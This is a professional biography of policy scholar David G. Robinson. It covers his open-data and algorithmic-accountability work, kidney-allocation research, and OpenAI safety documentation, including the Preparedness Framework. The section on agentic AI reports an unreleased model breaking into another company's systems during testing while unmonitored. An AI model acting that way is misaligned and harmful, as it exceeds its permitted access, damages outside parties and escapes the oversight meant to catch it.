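# David G. Robinson: a professional biography, from Princeton and Upturn to OpenAI

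## Education, Princeton and Upturn: opening automated decisions to outside scrutiny

David G. Robinson is an American technology-policy scholar who has spent most of his career working on how people outside a powerful computer system can find out what it does and gain some say over it. As an outside critic, he co-founded Upturn, a group that works with civil-rights organisations on technology, and wrote the book *Voices in the Code* (2022). He also worked on the problem inside a company that critics want to examine, leading the writing of safety reports at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until he resigned in autumn 2026.

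Much of his early work concerns automated decisions, those about a person that software makes or strongly shapes, such as a bail risk score or a place in a transplant queue. The software follows an algorithm, a well-defined set of steps towards some goal. Outside scrutiny means that people who neither built nor run such a system examine it.

His main posts, in order:

- **2007 to August 2009:** first associate director of the Center for Information Technology Policy, Princeton University
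- **2009:** begins at Yale Law School
- **2011:** founds, with Harlan Yu, the firm that became Upturn
- **2018 to 2021:** visiting scientist at Cornell University, where he developed *Voices in the Code*
- **Around 2022:** visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, and faculty member at Apple University
- **May 2023 to autumn 2026:** OpenAI

The Princeton dates come from the centre's own blog, Freedom to Tinker. The Cornell, Berkeley and Apple posts come from the Knight First Amendment Institute's biography, *David G. Robinson*. The month he joined OpenAI comes from *David Robinson*, an entry in the commercial directory The Org, which also lists an adjunct professorship at Georgetown's law school and a brief consultancy at the White House science office.

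His education is harder to document. An automatically compiled profile, me.sh's *David Robinson*, lists Princeton, Oxford and Yale. The Princeton centre confirmed in 2009 that he was leaving for law school at Yale, but the subjects and dates of his earlier degrees have no similar confirmation. He is sometimes confused with the data scientist David G. Robinson, who co-wrote *Text Mining with R*. Upcarta's community-edited page *David G. Robinson* credits *Voices in the Code* to someone with the data scientist's degrees, a Harvard degree in statistics and a Princeton doctorate in quantitative and computational biology.

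### Data first, websites second

At Princeton, Robinson helped manage a young research centre and took part in its studies of government information. The main product was *Government Data and the Invisible Hand* (Robinson, Yu et al., 2009), a paper he wrote with William Zeller, the computer scientist Edward Felten and Yu, who was then also a Princeton researcher. In it, they advised the incoming Obama administration to do less to present federal information to citizens. Instead, the government should publish the underlying data in a form that other people's software could read, and leave most of the website-building to them.

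Their case rested partly on how badly the existing sites worked. The Federal Communications Commission had kept the same basic site structure since 2001, and visitors could not search the text of filings even when the agency had received them as searchable files. Robinson and colleagues did not blame the staff, because a compliance checklist for federal web designers covered twenty-four separate regulatory regimes. Each was defensible, but together they were stifling. Meanwhile Joshua Tauberer, a graduate student in linguistics, had built GovTrack.us in his spare time to combine bills, speeches and votes from Congress. He had to reprocess tens of thousands of web pages to recover data that the government already held in better form.

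The remedy was for agencies to put all their public data online for free, in structured formats and at permanent addresses. To stop them from neglecting this duty, a rule would require every agency's own website to use the same data feed as the public. If the feed broke, the agency's site would break too. This is a neat design because it gives officials a selfish reason to keep the data available to outsiders.

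The four argued that if nobody built a site for some dull but necessary set of records, the government should keep running one at public expense. They expected such cases to be rare, but supported that forecast only with examples of successful volunteers, not a count of neglected data. Citizens who distrusted a private site could check a digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing that a record came from the agency and that nobody had altered it since. The four doubted that more money would secure both good websites and good data, because the same official would usually be responsible for both and would attend to the more visible one.

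In 2009, Robinson testified at a House oversight hearing about plans to put economic-stimulus data online. By 2012, he and Yu had a reservation about the movement they had encouraged. In *The New Ambiguity of 'Open Government'*, Yu and Robinson (2012) pointed out that "open government" had once meant politically sensitive disclosure, the kind the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 exists to force, but had come to cover any government data in a convenient format. Budapest and Szeged, for example, published machine-readable transit timetables that let Google Maps plan bus journeys but did nothing to check Hungary's increasingly authoritarian government.

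Yu and Robinson proposed asking two separate questions about any release. The first, about technology, is whether the data is adaptable, so that others can easily reuse it, or inert, like a scanned page. The second, about purpose, is whether the release mainly improves services or mainly helps the public hold officials to account. A bus timetable can be highly adaptable and contribute nothing to accountability. They listed their own 2009 paper among the writings that had made the broader case for government use of the internet. They also had American evidence for their worry. Obama's Open Government Directive required each agency to publish at least three "high-value" datasets, and many agencies met the requirement with data already available elsewhere.

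A published reply, *The Uncertain Relationship Between Open Data and Accountability*, accepted their distinction and argued that even politically important data does little unless it reaches the public and citizens have some means of acting on it. It also argued that Yu and Robinson had overlooked ways for citizens to take part in decisions. The criticism seems fair, and Robinson later made participation the subject of his book.

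### From Robinson + Yu to Upturn

By then, Yu and Robinson had founded a firm, Robinson + Yu, that helped clients apply internet technologies to civic problems. Its focus shifted from the data governments publish to the decisions governments and companies make with data. In 2014, Yu, Robinson and their colleague Aaron Rieke published *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future*. One of its cases was a Chicago police programme that sent officers or letters to selected people's homes with a tailored warning and an offer of social services.

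By August 2016 the firm was called Upturn, and its closest partners were civil-rights groups. The change of subject makes sense, since someone refused a loan or held in jail because of a score has a more urgent claim to know how the system works than someone looking for a regulatory filing. But the 2009 remedy, publishing everything in a reusable form, fits such systems poorly because the records are private and some of the rules stop working once people know them.

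### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

Robinson and Yu took up that difficulty in *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), written with five co-authors, including Felten and the computer scientist Joshua Kroll. The paper challenged the view, then dominant among legal scholars, that transparency would make automated decisions accountable. It argued that publishing a program's source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability.

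Access to source code is insufficient partly because reading code is a poor way to predict what a program will do. The Heartbleed flaw, a security hole that threatened most internet users, remained for two years in code that anyone could inspect. Machine learning makes prediction harder because the computer derives its decision rule from past examples, so the code shows the method of learning but not the rule. Running the program on test cases helps, but a tester can try only a small share of the possible inputs. Computer scientists have also proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given interesting property.

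Even a reader who understood the code perfectly would not know whether the agency had used it in her case. And if the decision involved chance, an official could run a fair program repeatedly until a favoured applicant won, then publish only the last run.

Publication is often unnecessary because other methods can give people the assurance they want. It can also do harm, since tax cheats who know what triggers an audit will avoid the triggers, and the inputs to a credit decision include private financial records. Kroll and colleagues therefore set a narrower goal, which they called procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker applies the same announced rules in every case. The rules must exist before anyone knows whom they will affect, each result must be reproducible from the rules and the inputs, and no interested party may control any random element.

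The approach relies mainly on two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, the digital equivalent of a document in a sealed envelope. An agency takes a file *x* and a secret opening key *r*, then computes and publishes a short string, *c* = Com(*x*, *r*). Nobody can work out *x* from *c* (the commitment is "hiding"), and nobody can feasibly find a different file and key that produce the same *c* (it is "binding"). If a court later orders the agency to reveal *x* and *r*, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the file has not changed since the agency published *c*.

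A commitment alone does not stop an agency from sealing meaningless data, or from losing the key when the contents would embarrass it. The second tool, the zero-knowledge proof, addresses this by letting someone prove that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. An agency can commit to its rule *f*, a person's data *x* and the outcome *y*, then prove that the sealed values satisfy *y* = *f*(*x*). The public can check the proof without seeing any of them.

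The authors worked out how this could apply to the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department offers 50,000 permanent-residence visas a year to people from under-represented countries. The software puts applicants from each of six regions in random order, and those at the top go forward to screening. Programming errors and lax management produced wrong results in the 2012 round. Some would-be immigrants also suspected the US government of picking favourites, and winners could face reprisals from people who took a win as proof of secret collaboration with the United States. Publishing the code would not have let anyone repeat the draw, because the program drew new random numbers on each run, and publishing the applicants' names would have exposed them.

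In a toy version, four people, numbered 3, 5, 8 and 9, apply for two visas. The rule multiplies each number by a random "seed", divides by 11 and ranks the applicants by the remainder, lowest first. With a seed of 7, the remainders are 10, 2, 1 and 8, so applicants 8 and 5 win. With a seed of 4, they are 1, 9, 10 and 3, so applicants 3 and 9 win. Both results follow the published rule, so an official who can choose the seed after seeing the list can choose the winners.

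The redesign takes that choice away by fixing the order of events:

1. Well before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its program.
2. When applications close, it publishes a commitment to the full list of applicants.
3. Only then does a public ceremony, perhaps with outside organisations taking part, produce the seed.
4. The department runs the program and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed program, given the sealed list and the public seed, produced the announced result.

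Applicant 3, who loses when the seed is 7, can now be confident that the same program ranked everyone and that nobody picked the seed to keep her out. She learns nothing about the other three applicants. If she still has doubts, a court can open the envelopes.

The scheme still requires some trust, because a dishonest department could add invented applicants to the list before sealing it and give their places to friends. The authors acknowledged this gap and pointed to research on secure voting for ways to close it. An oversight body would also have to check that the sealed program follows the statute. The scheme has to be part of the system's design from the start.

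A larger objection is that a procedure can be consistent and still unjust. A lottery that excluded one nationality by rule would pass every step above. Kroll and colleagues conceded that procedural regularity does not guarantee that the practices "are themselves good policy". They argued that regularity has to come first, because there is little use in debating the fairness of a rule if nobody can tell whether the agency applied it. They added that the same tools can certify any substantive property that a second program can test. A lender could prove, for instance, that an applicant's credit score would have been the same with the gender reversed.

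That answer works when people can agree on a precise test in advance, but discrimination is often hard to define so precisely. The authors give the example of New York's stop-and-frisk programme. From 2004 to 2012, 83% of the people whom police stopped were Black or Hispanic, though those groups made up 52% of the city's residents. A program that learned from those stops could send officers back to the same people without ever receiving race as an input. The authors left the definition of fairness to policymakers and wanted review after the fact to continue. *Odd Numbers*, an essay in the magazine Real Life, also argued that algorithms alone cannot meaningfully hold other algorithms accountable.

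### Police forecasts and bail scores

Predictive policing systems use data to forecast where crimes may happen or who may be involved in them. For Upturn's *Stuck in a Pattern* (2016), Robinson and his colleague Logan Koepke surveyed the 50 largest US police forces, along with a few others that had considered the technology, and gathered what the public record showed about each system. At least 20 of the 50 had used one, and at least 11 more were exploring the idea. They found a policy governing the use of these systems only in Chicago. Vendors treated their methods as trade secrets and sometimes withheld them even from the police departments that bought the systems.

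When Robinson summarized the report for Upturn, he knew of two rigorous, independent American evaluations of whether predictive policing reduced crime, both by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. One concluded that an early version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored individuals, did not appear to have reduced gun violence. The other found no statistical evidence that a program built by the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, had reduced crime. Several studies by people who build such tools did report benefits. Two evaluations of local programs cannot show that predictive policing fails everywhere, and Robinson claimed only that the tools "may not make anyone safer". Police forces had little independent evidence of the tools' effects when they adopted them.

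The report's other argument is that police records are only indirect evidence of where crime occurred, because they show where officers went and what they did there. If a system trained on those records sends more patrols to a neighbourhood, officers will record more offences there, and the new records will seem to confirm the forecast. Robinson found that departments tended to respond to forecasts with more enforcement and seldom with different tactics, which worsens the distortion. He did not want police to give up on data, but he recommended independent testing, public approval before a force deploys a system, and measures that also count the downsides of policing, such as uses of coercive authority and the experience of crime victims.

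On the day the report appeared, seventeen organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the NAACP, issued a joint statement that Upturn had helped to draft. The statement, the ACLU's *Predictive Policing Today* (2016), charged that police were using the tools mainly to concentrate enforcement in communities they already over-policed. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights publicised both the statement and the report in *Civil Rights and Tech Advocates Sound Alarm on Racial Bias* (2016).

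PredPol, a vendor whose customers included the Los Angeles police, answered such criticism by saying that its algorithm used no data on race and so eliminated the possibility of civil-rights violations seen with other systems, according to The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology. The reply misses Upturn's point. Even if PredPol had supplied a flawless cryptographic proof that its software ignored race, the crime reports behind the forecasts would have been just as skewed. The Markup also noted that there were still few independent empirical reviews, because the companies had not released their raw data. By 2017, about a third of large agencies were already using predictive software, according to a report funded by the Justice Department and cited by The Markup (2020).

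Outsiders could do more once they had data. When Chicago's list became available, Upturn found almost 400,000 people on it. According to the police department, nearly 290,000 of them had scores high enough to bring extra scrutiny. Age was the most important factor in a person's score.

Koepke and Robinson turned next to bail. Legislators in all fifty states had changed their pretrial systems within five years, hoping to jail fewer people awaiting trial, and many courts had adopted risk assessment instruments, statistical tools that use past cases to forecast which defendants a judge can safely release. Critics mostly worried about racial disparities and opaque formulas. *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson's paper, argues that successful reform also makes the forecasts wrong. Suppose 20 of every 100 defendants of a certain kind used to miss their court date, and the figure drops to 10 after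 a county starts sending reminders. A tool built on the old records will still estimate the risk at 20%, and judges who rely on it will keep people in jail based on twice the actual risk.

Publishing the formula would not expose this error. Someone has to compare the scores with what happens after the reform, and even that comparison is incomplete, because a defendant who stays in jail cannot show that he would have returned to court. Supporters of the tools think regular checks can manage such problems. Chicago Policy Review's *Risk Assessment Instruments as a Part of Bail Reform* (2023) describes a research review that recommends keeping the instruments and routinely testing them for accuracy, for consistency between the people who score defendants, and for differences across race and gender. Unlike a single validation before launch, this testing would meet Koepke and Robinson's objection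 if the testers used fresh outcomes and courts corrected the scores promptly.

According to the Knight biography, Robinson led Upturn before his Cornell appointment, so he had probably handed over the role by about 2018. Yu stayed on as executive director until 2026. Under Yu, Upturn extended its research and advocacy to tenant screening, hiring discrimination, payday lending and the automated systems that help decide who receives Medicaid and other public benefits.

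## Voices in the Code: public participation in the kidney allocation algorithm

Two of his students gave Robinson the subject of his book. While living in Washington, he taught a seminar at Georgetown's law school, "Governing Automated Decisions", mostly about judges and other officials who used software they did not understand. The students told him they had found people governing automated decisions fairly well, in the system that decides who gets a donated kidney. He wanted them to write about it, but both were about to start practising law. A couple of years later he left for Cornell to write about it himself, as he told Princeton Alumni Weekly. He worked on the book at Cornell's AI policy and practice initiative, and by the time it came out he had moved to Berkeley's Social Science Matrix and to Apple University, which trains Apple's employees.

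At Cornell he also co-wrote "Roles for Computing in Social Change" (Abebe and co-authors, 2020), which argued that computing can help reformers in modest ways, such as measuring a problem or making an institution state its rules exactly. *Voices in the Code* addresses who should settle the moral choices inside a technical system, a question the paper leaves open.

Such choices can be hard to spot. As Robinson was finishing the book, data scientists at the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that runs the transplant system, called to ask him how many decimal places they should use in patients' scores. He first thought the question was technical. But there is no medical difference between two patients whose scores differ only in the fourteenth decimal place, so ranking them by that digit is effectively random, even though it looks like a measurement. The callers wanted to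 be honest about that. Robinson calls numbers used this way a "moral anesthetic", because it is easier to say that Alice has more points than that Bob must stay on dialysis. He thinks the anesthetic is sometimes useful, since somebody has to choose.

### From waiting time to life-years

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, made a Teflon tube that allowed patients to have dialysis repeatedly, perhaps for years. He had four machines and far more dying patients than they could treat. Scribner held that doctors had no special expertise in ethics, so a committee of local people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, chose who would get treatment. The committee closed after reports that it favoured male breadwinners caused an outcry. Robinson, in the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, credited it with starting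 a tradition of public involvement. In the early 1970s Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for everyone who needed it, but no budget could provide a kidney for everyone who needed one. Once the drug cyclosporine made transplants between strangers practical in the early 1980s, someone had to rank the patients waiting for kidneys.

The first national rules favoured close tissue matches. As anti-rejection drugs improved, matching mattered less, and time on the waiting list became the main factor. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules, described the drawbacks in its *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012). Many long-lasting kidneys went to patients with few years left, while patients with long lives ahead got kidneys that wore out and had to be replaced. Waiting time also counted only from when a doctor put the patient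 on the list, which gave people with good medical care an advantage.

In 2004 the OPTN's board asked for a design based on survival. The resulting plan, life years from transplant, was simple in principle. For each kidney, the OPTN would estimate how long each candidate would live with it, subtract how long they would live on dialysis, and offer it to the person with the biggest difference. If a kidney would add fifteen years to one patient's life and six to another's, the first patient would get it. Doctors in particular liked the idea because it counted every year of life equally.

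In February 2007 several hundred people, including transplant recipients and living donors, met at an airport hotel in Dallas to discuss a proposed plan for allocating kidneys. Analysts showed them a graph in which the share of kidneys going to patients in their twenties rose from 7% to 23%, while the share going to people in their fifties fell by about half. The lunchtime speaker was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer and marathon runner with an inherited kidney disease. He had delayed his need for a transplant by looking after himself for decades, and the plan would put him at a disadvantage for having done so. Robinson told this story at a panel on the book, and Hendrix (2023) published the panel's transcript as *Voices in the Code*. Others objected that the plan favored people who were otherwise healthy when their kidneys failed, and who tended to be wealthier and whiter. Kidney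 failure is three to four times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, partly because of diabetes, high blood pressure and poor access to care.

After a second forum in 2009, the OPTN's kidney committee turned to the idea of favouring candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. Critics said this might breach the Age Discrimination Act, and the committee dropped the idea after taking legal advice. In September 2012 it proposed a compromise, which took effect in December 2014.

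The patients' influence on this outcome is less clear than Robinson suggests. He says the life-years plan fell because the public found it unfair. In 2012 the committee said the problem was complexity, citing professionals' complaints that a candidate's priority could swing from one offer to the next and that transplant programmes might not be able to keep everyone's medical tests up to date. Robinson's best evidence is that the experts began by wanting to maximise benefit, got something very different, and in many cases are still angry about it. The committee also said it wanted a plan that would not substantially reduce any group's access, which is close to what Grawe had asked for. Complexity and perceived unfairness probably both counted against the life-years plan.

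### How the adopted rule ranks patients

The kidney allocation system grades the kidney as well as the patient. The kidney's grade depends on facts about the donor, such as age and medical history, and a grade of 20% or less marks the fifth of kidneys that should last longest. An adult patient's grade, the estimated post-transplant survival score, also runs from 0% (best) to 100%. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) gives the formula, which with its diabetes terms gathered together is:

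raw score = 0.047*A* + 0.398*T* + 0.315 ln(*Y* + 1) + 0.130*N* + *D* × [1.262 − 0.015*A* − 0.237*T* − 0.099 ln(*Y* + 1) − 0.348*N*]

*A* is the patient's age minus 25, or zero for patients under 25, and *Y* is years on dialysis. *T* is 1 if the patient has had an earlier organ transplant, *N* is 1 if the patient has not started dialysis, and *D* is 1 if the patient has diabetes. Otherwise, each of these three is 0.

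Maria and Tom are two invented patients. Both are 40, have spent three years on dialysis, and have never had a transplant, and both have an *A* of 15 and an ln(*Y* + 1) of 1.386. Tom has diabetes.

- **Maria:** 0.047 × 15 + 0.315 × 1.386 = 0.705 + 0.437 = 1.142
- **Tom:** (0.047 − 0.015) × 15 + (0.315 − 0.099) × 1.386 + 1.262 = 0.480 + 0.299 + 1.262 = 2.041

OPTN's *EPTS Mapping Table* (2025) converts these raw scores into percentages by comparing them with the scores of every adult on the waiting list at the end of 2024. Maria gets 12% and Tom 40%. The cutoff is 20%, a raw score of about 1.520, so Maria has priority for the best fifth of kidneys and Tom does not. Nobody aged 60 can qualify, because even without diabetes the age term alone is 1.645.

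Within the priority group, the survival score makes no further difference. Maria does not outrank someone with a score of 19%, because the system ranks patients in the group by points, largely for time spent waiting. The score plays no part in allocating the other four fifths of kidneys, so Tom will usually come before Maria if he has waited longer. He can also be offered one of the best kidneys if the nearby patients in the priority group cannot use it.

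The score is a weak predictor, so it is better suited to sorting people into two broad groups than to finer distinctions. Given two transplant recipients, it correctly predicts which will live longer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model with every available variable reaches only about 72%, so the committee gave up little accuracy by asking for just four factors so that people could follow the calculation.

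Tom's diabetes lowers his priority, and diabetes is one of the conditions that make kidney failure more common in communities with poor medical care. The objection to the life-years plan therefore still applies to the compromise, though only for a fifth of the kidneys.

Two less contested changes may have mattered as much. Waiting time now counts from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joins the list years later. Patients with antibodies that would attack almost any donor's kidney also get a large bonus. In 2010, the hardest to match received 0.09 compatible offers a year, compared with about 17 for patients without such antibodies. The 2012 plan gave the hardest-to-match patients 202 points, as many as they would earn from 202 years of waiting.

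### Results since 2014

Older patients have not lost out in the way the Dallas graph suggested they would. In the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, Lentine, Smith and colleagues reported 24.6 deceased-donor transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting among candidates aged 65 and over, the highest rate of any age group for the first time since 2014. The rate was 24.1 for candidates aged 18 to 34 and lowest, at 20.9, for those aged 50 to 64, Grawe's age group in 2007. These rates do not show the quality of the kidneys, and older candidates are more willing to accept those least likely to last.

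The bonus for hard-to-match patients worked quickly. Their share of deceased-donor transplants rose sharply to 12.5% in 2015, then fell to 7.1% by 2024. Robinson showed the panel a chart in which transplant rates for different racial groups converged after the new rules began, and he pointed to the change in how the system counts waiting time. It is hard to say whether the rules produced the 8,380 extra years of life annually that the committee forecast, because the donor supply grew and later policies changed the rules again.

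One of those policies corrected an error that the decade of debate had not addressed. A patient not yet on dialysis can start to earn waiting time once estimated kidney function falls to a set level. Laboratories had long used an equation with an adjustment for race that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, so those patients reached the threshold later. From January 2023 the OPTN required transplant programmes to give affected patients back the lost time. By 2024 Black candidates had the highest rate of deceased-donor transplants, 26.5 per 100 patient-years. A study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues linked the policy to an increase in transplants, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026). ConsultantLive's *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted Black kidney candidates* reported that other groups' transplants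 did not fall as a result, though the rate for Black patients has since slipped. UNOS is trying to get out of a proposed class action over the old equation by arguing that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the figures, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. Although that is a legal defence, it also describes what the public debate about the algorithm missed, which was a harmful assumption in a number that hospitals fed into it.

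The more serious problem in 2025 and 2026 is that the people placing kidneys often do not follow the ranking. Transplant officials use the term "allocation out of sequence" when an organ goes to someone other than the next patient on the computer's list, in breach of policy. Kidney transplants of this kind rose from 342 in 2020, 2% of deceased-donor transplants, to 2,927 in 2023, or 16%, according to Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025). The share of kidneys discarded also rose over those years, although one defence of the practice is that it saves kidneys that would otherwise go to waste. Researchers found that patients who got a kidney out of sequence were more likely to have private insurance and more education than those who got the same donor's other kidney in the proper order, HCPLive (2026) reported.

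The federal health department launched a public dashboard in August 2025 to track skipped patients. Across all organs, the rate that June was 15.2%, down from 19% for 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. HRSA's *A Year in Review* records that the government also told the OPTN to pause work on continuous distribution, a planned replacement that would merge all the factors into a single score, until it had dealt with the skipping of patients. In April 2026 the OPTN's board heard that reforms were advancing but would depend heavily on computer systems and timing (OPTN, 2026). The 2014 design, with its later amendments, is therefore still the official rule, but a sizeable minority of kidneys have been allocated outside it.

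### Four practices

Robinson sorts the usual proposals for governing important algorithms into participation, transparency, forecasting and auditing. People in the transplant field had used all four for years without thinking of their work as AI ethics.

Public participation gives the people affected by an algorithm a say in its design. Robinson at first thought of public opinion as something like ore that officials would dig up and feed into the process. He found that people changed their minds as they argued, and came to agree on what would at least be an improvement. But he did not consider the outreach a model for others. One activist, Grawe, heard about the Dallas meeting through a patients' group, and another got involved because his own kidney doctor sat on the policy committee. Anyone else needed enough money and good enough health to fly to a hotel on a working day. In an email that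 later became public, the head of UNOS had compared public participation to putting a toddler's drawing on the wall. Robinson found the comparison troubling, but thought the kidney case contradicted it because the plan had changed so much.

By transparency, Robinson means that outsiders can understand a system, which takes more than publishing it. Officials issued a plain-language guide with the 2012 plan, the *Kidney Proposal FAQ* (2012), which explained, for instance, that a kidney graded 20% would probably outlast 80% of those available. Robinson told the panel that earlier in his career he had argued that wider participation would follow if governments released their data. He now thinks somebody has to pay for the summaries and graphs, though whoever makes them gains power over the debate.

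Forecasting means working out a rule's effects before anyone adopts it. The Dallas graph showed a roomful of non-statisticians what was at stake, and the committee went on to run more than 50 simulations. The committee was wrong, or at least too hopeful, in expecting the new rules to reduce the number of unused kidneys. Lentine and colleagues found that by 2024, 29.3% of kidneys recovered for transplant went unused, though much else had changed by then, including the distances kidneys travel.

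The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients provides independent auditing, since it analyses the system but does not run it. Most of the figures above exist because of that arrangement. Auditing did not catch every problem in time, however. Analysts agreed on a definition of out-of-sequence allocation only in June 2025, when the practice had been spreading for years. An audit of the waiting list also does little for people who never get onto it. Regulators judge transplant centres by their success rates, and Robinson heard one surgeon say, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world." Being judged this way gives centres a reason to turn away patients who may struggle to keep up with treatment.

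### Could anyone else do this?

Ten years was a long time to spend on the rule while people were dying on the waiting list, and Deborah Raji, a computer scientist on the panel, pointed out that bringing in more perspectives also makes the problem more complicated. Robinson answers that one national rule governs many thousands of transplants, so even a large effort to get it right is small per decision, and a central body can do analysis that patients could never afford. His argument is persuasive for kidneys but much less so for a county court choosing a bail tool, because the court makes fewer decisions and probably has no separate registry for checking the results.

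The experts also decided what was up for discussion. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell, another panellist, said that framing the debate as utility against equity was itself a moral choice that could silence people. Robinson found that the debate scarcely touched on geography, the clearest example, although under the old zones two patients in the same condition could have very different chances depending on where they lived. Then Miriam Holman, a young woman who needed new lungs, sued over the zones, and federal officials began changing the rules within days. Robinson learned of this late in his research and realised that he could no longer tell a simple story of public participation succeeding. He thought the lawsuit was right about the zones, but that a rushed hearing, with a leading law firm working free for one patient, was a poor way to make policy. In 2021, a circle of 250 nautical miles around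 the donor's hospital replaced the local zones for kidneys.

A committee seat still does not guarantee much influence. Every OPTN organ committee has at least two patient, donor or caregiver members, according to OPTN (2025). In a February 2026 letter from patient groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that someone appeared to have overridden the lung committee's unanimous advice, and asked for an explanation.

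Robinson himself raised a deeper difficulty. Surveys suggest that members of the public would put former alcoholics lower on the list for livers, even when those patients would do better than others. Many people who call for participation, he noted, assume it will produce the answer they already favour. He did not resolve the difficulty, and it is hard to see how he could without deciding whether a fair process makes a result right.

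Raji suggested putting some of the effort elsewhere. Designers who consult a few patients can easily treat one as speaking for all. She wanted people to be able to find out that an algorithm had been used to make a decision about them, challenge that decision, and bring in outside auditors after launch. The race correction fits her argument, since it came years after the public meetings ended. It is also consistent with Robinson's case for auditing, so Raji and Robinson disagree mainly about emphasis.

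DemocracySpot's *Voices in the Code* (2022), a blog review of the book, praised Robinson for describing something that worked in a debate full of failures. Robinson himself says the kidney system is far from perfect, and he calls successful democracy "a hot mess" that ends in a compromise people can live with until they improve it. The system also has unusual advantages: federal law behind it, a single national list, decades of data, and an organ that everyone regards as a gift. When Princeton Alumni Weekly asked whether the same ideas apply to private organisations, Robinson said it would depend. A university that spends taxpayers' money has a stronger reason to make its rules public than a private one, he said, and commerce was still "a frontier".

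## At OpenAI: policy planning, the Preparedness Framework and safety reports

Robinson joined OpenAI in May 2023, having spent most of his career asking governments and companies to explain their systems to outsiders. The Org lists his fields there as policy planning and safety systems, but does not say when he moved from the first to the second. In the safety systems job, Robinson, who is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, led the team that documented OpenAI's models for people outside the company. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, described the team as a conduit between the engineers and the interested public. Its members had to be close enough to the technical work to understand it and able to explain it in ordinary language.

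Some coverage of his departure overstated his role. In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Engadget's Chen (2026) called him the company's "former safety lead". It is safer to say, as Bloomberg did, that he "previously led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team" (*OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Johannes Heidecke was the head of safety systems from 2024, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

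### Two papers

Robinson co-authored two OpenAI papers in his first years there. The first, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), is about AI agents, which can pursue complex goals with little supervision. Few people used such systems at the time. The paper argues that model developers, the businesses that deploy agents and the people who use them should agree on their responsibilities early, so that someone is accountable for any harm.

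They proposed seven practices. Someone should check that an agent is reliable enough for its task, and a person should approve its most consequential actions. Developers should give agents cautious default behaviour, keep their reasoning readable and have a second AI system monitor them. It should also be possible to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it, and to switch it off. OpenAI did not always follow this advice. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that one of the company's unreleased models broke into another company's systems during testing in 2026, and that no monitor was running on it because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

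The second paper, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel, Robinson and colleagues, 2024), was closer to his earlier subject. Research on algorithmic fairness had mostly dealt with institutions that judge people, such as courts that use bail scores. Chatbot users ask for help on their own behalf, and the researchers tested whether ChatGPT would serve them differently because of their names. They gave the model the same request many times and changed only the user's name. When asked for five simple projects for "ECE", an older model suggested early childhood education projects to Jessica and electrical and computer engineering projects to William.

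To protect users' privacy, a second language model compared the answers and judged which differences reflected a harmful stereotype. It agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender, but less often on race. The study covered six models and 66 kinds of task. The quality of the answers did not depend on the user's name. Harmful stereotypes appeared in roughly one response in 1,000 on average and one in 100 in the worst cases. They were more common in open-ended tasks such as writing a story. Even a rate of one in 1,000 means a great many such answers in a product as widely used as ChatGPT. Outsiders could copy the method, but only OpenAI could apply it to its users' private conversations.

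### The Preparedness Framework

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of Robinson's resignation essay, he also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework. This written policy sets out which severe risks the company tracks and what safeguards each risk level requires. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and the current one in April 2025.

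OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly cause such harm, if tests can measure it, and if the danger is new and either immediate or impossible to undo. Three areas meet these criteria, and each has two thresholds.

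| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
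| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does research at a superhuman level, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse. OpenAI must protect it from theft during development and have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates an unprecedented danger, so it also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards would be, and its rule was to halt further development until it had.

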